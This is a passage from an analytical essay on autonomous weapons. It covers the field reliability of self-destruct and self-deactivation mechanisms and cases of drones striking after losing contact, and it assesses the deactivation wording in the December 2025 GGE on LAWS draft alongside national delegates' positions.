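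### How well such mechanisms worked in the field

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War of 1991. The Pentagon's stated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 implied that about 12 would remain. According to a 2002 report by the US Government Accountability Office, a clearance company found nearly 2,000 in one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield. Even if no others remained elsewhere, that is 1.7 per cent of the total, or about 170 times the stated rate. Some may never have armed and so could not have worked as mines. The figure would still meet the later standard of 10 per cent after 30 days, which suggests that standard is lenient.

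The Israeli M85 bomblet did worse. It has a mechanism that should destroy it if the main fuse fails, and its supporters cited failure rates of around 1 per cent. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war and concluded in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) that about 10 per cent had failed. Bomblets are often tested on flat, hard ground, but in combat they may land in mud, on a slope or in a tree.

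Old naval mines also remain a problem. In September 2022, during the war in Ukraine, a drifting mine damaged the Romanian minesweeper *Lt. Dimitrie Nicolescu* in the Black Sea. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the mines adrift there. The mine that hit the ship was still live, although states had agreed in a treaty more than a century earlier that drifting mines must become harmless.

None of these devices had to recognise a target, and a modern electronic timer may be more reliable than a bomblet's mechanical fuse. But the cases are a good reason to test expiry under field conditions instead of accepting the manufacturer's figure. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 faultless trials. Testers can run most of them on the timer alone, without destroying a munition each time, but they should include units that have spent years in storage.

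If its timer fails, a loitering munition still runs out of fuel within hours and falls, perhaps with a live warhead. A mine or moored torpedo can keep attacking for as long as its battery lasts, so it needs a much more reliable timer and an independent backup.

### Weapons that attack after losing contact

Reports of drones that "attack on their own" after jamming cover cases with very different delays before the attack. In the best-established practice in Ukraine, a pilot marks a target on the video, and software steers the drone through the last stretch of the attack, even if hills or jamming then cut the link. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Such figures depend on accounts from people who make and use the drones, but armies would have little reason to buy the equipment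 in large numbers if it did not help.

In this case, a person has chosen the vehicle, usually seconds earlier. If ten seconds pass between loss of the link and impact, the 12-hour model puts the chance of a relevant change at about 0.02 per cent. The pilot can no longer abort, and someone may still walk into the weapon's path, but the pilot's knowledge is almost current.

The lag is much longer for long-range attack drones. The basic version of the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia has used on a large scale against Ukraine, flies to coordinates that people enter before launch. At about 180 kilometres an hour, it takes five and a half hours to fly 1,000 kilometres. It does not select its own target, so it falls outside the definition of LAWS. But the people at the coordinates can change during the flight, just as they can in the valley. An arms factory may still be a lawful target when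 the drone arrives, but a night shift may have started work there since launch.

Ukraine's security service made a stronger claim about its attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. It said some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and detonated when they reached designated targets. Satellite pictures and video confirm that the attack destroyed aircraft, but they do not show which drones had lost contact or what the software did. Even by the service's account, people had designated the targets in advance.

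In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described captured examples of Russia's V2U munition, which contained a processor powerful enough for image recognition. The wreckage supports the claim that the V2U could search for targets without a communications link. It does not prove that a particular V2U selected its own target in an attack, because an operator could have marked the target first. Proving that would require either a flight log or a recording of the communications together with the software's output.

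Manufacturers' claims are the least useful evidence of what happens in combat. A brochure's claim that a weapon can operate without communications may refer to navigation, the final approach or the choice of target. The Harpy's design shows that it can hunt for radars, but not how long any particular Harpy searched before it struck.

The public record therefore supports some confidence that weapons do strike after losing contact, and that some strike hours after the last human input. It is hard to find independently documented cases in which a mobile weapon searched for hours without contact and then selected its own target. Secrecy may partly explain this, since normally only the user has any surviving log.

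### Whether "in a timely manner and/or" is enough

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 gives two alternatives, but only the automatic mechanism remains if no human can reach the weapon. The draft sets no deadline for that mechanism to act, no maximum failure rate and no event that should trigger it.

The draft doesn't define self-deactivation either. Amended Protocol II defines it as the irreversible exhaustion of a component that the weapon needs, such as a battery. If the same meaning applied here, almost any battery-powered weapon would eventually qualify, even one that went on attacking for six months. Any limit on how long it could attack would have to come from the draft's separate call to limit duration. According to the United Nations transcript, China wanted to remove duration and geographical scope from that list. It also proposed that states incorporate deactivation and self-destruction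 "as needed".

The loose wording is defensible, partly because a single time limit would suit few weapons. An hour is long for a munition above a village but short for a torpedo waiting in a closed strait. The clause was also one of several measures, including a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Together, the measures could rule out a 24-hour search of the valley even without a number in the deactivation clause. The ICRC acknowledged during the debate that they set no maximum time or area.

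Ireland proposed that humans keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation". Singapore objected, citing air defence, and Finland objected to the same words, citing the point of no return. Both objections are right about the last seconds of an attack, but neither is a reason to exempt people from rechecking a valley during the 20 hours before a munition finds a target.

Norway's position deals better with a long delay. Its delegate said that a decision before activation can be enough but will not always be, because the duty of constant care requires reassessment as circumstances change. Norway wanted people to be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one, though it did not ask for permanent control. Pakistan pointed out that without such a requirement, a state could decide in good faith before the attack that everything would be lawful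 and consider its duty done, regardless of whether it could still restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act.

This distinction shows the weakness of "and/or". A careful commander can set an expiry time for a weapon nobody can contact, but cannot act on what a patrol reports an hour later. In 2019 the ICRC called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate absolute minimum requirements. It noted that industry standards for robots such as self-driving cars are similarly strict, though those standards accept a fail-safe as an alternative to deactivation. An armed munition in the air has no fail-safe as harmless as that of a factory robot, which can stand still behind a fence.

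The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions offers a firmer model. It exempts certain weapons whose few submunitions each detect and attack a single target, but only if every submunition has both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. Requiring both mechanisms was sensible, although it does not guarantee that they work.

For a weapon that people can normally reach, "and" would again be the better word, so that the weapon has both a stop command for changes somebody notices and an expiry for changes nobody notices. For a weapon they cannot reach, a useful clause would require the state to set a latest time for attack, counted from the last check of the area, together with a tested failure rate and an independent backup. The clause could let each state choose the figures but require it to justify them for the place of use. A navy might then be able to justify two days in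 a closed strait. If the brigade accepts a 5 per cent risk that its information is out of date, it would have to limit an unreachable munition over the valley to 37 minutes or use a different weapon.
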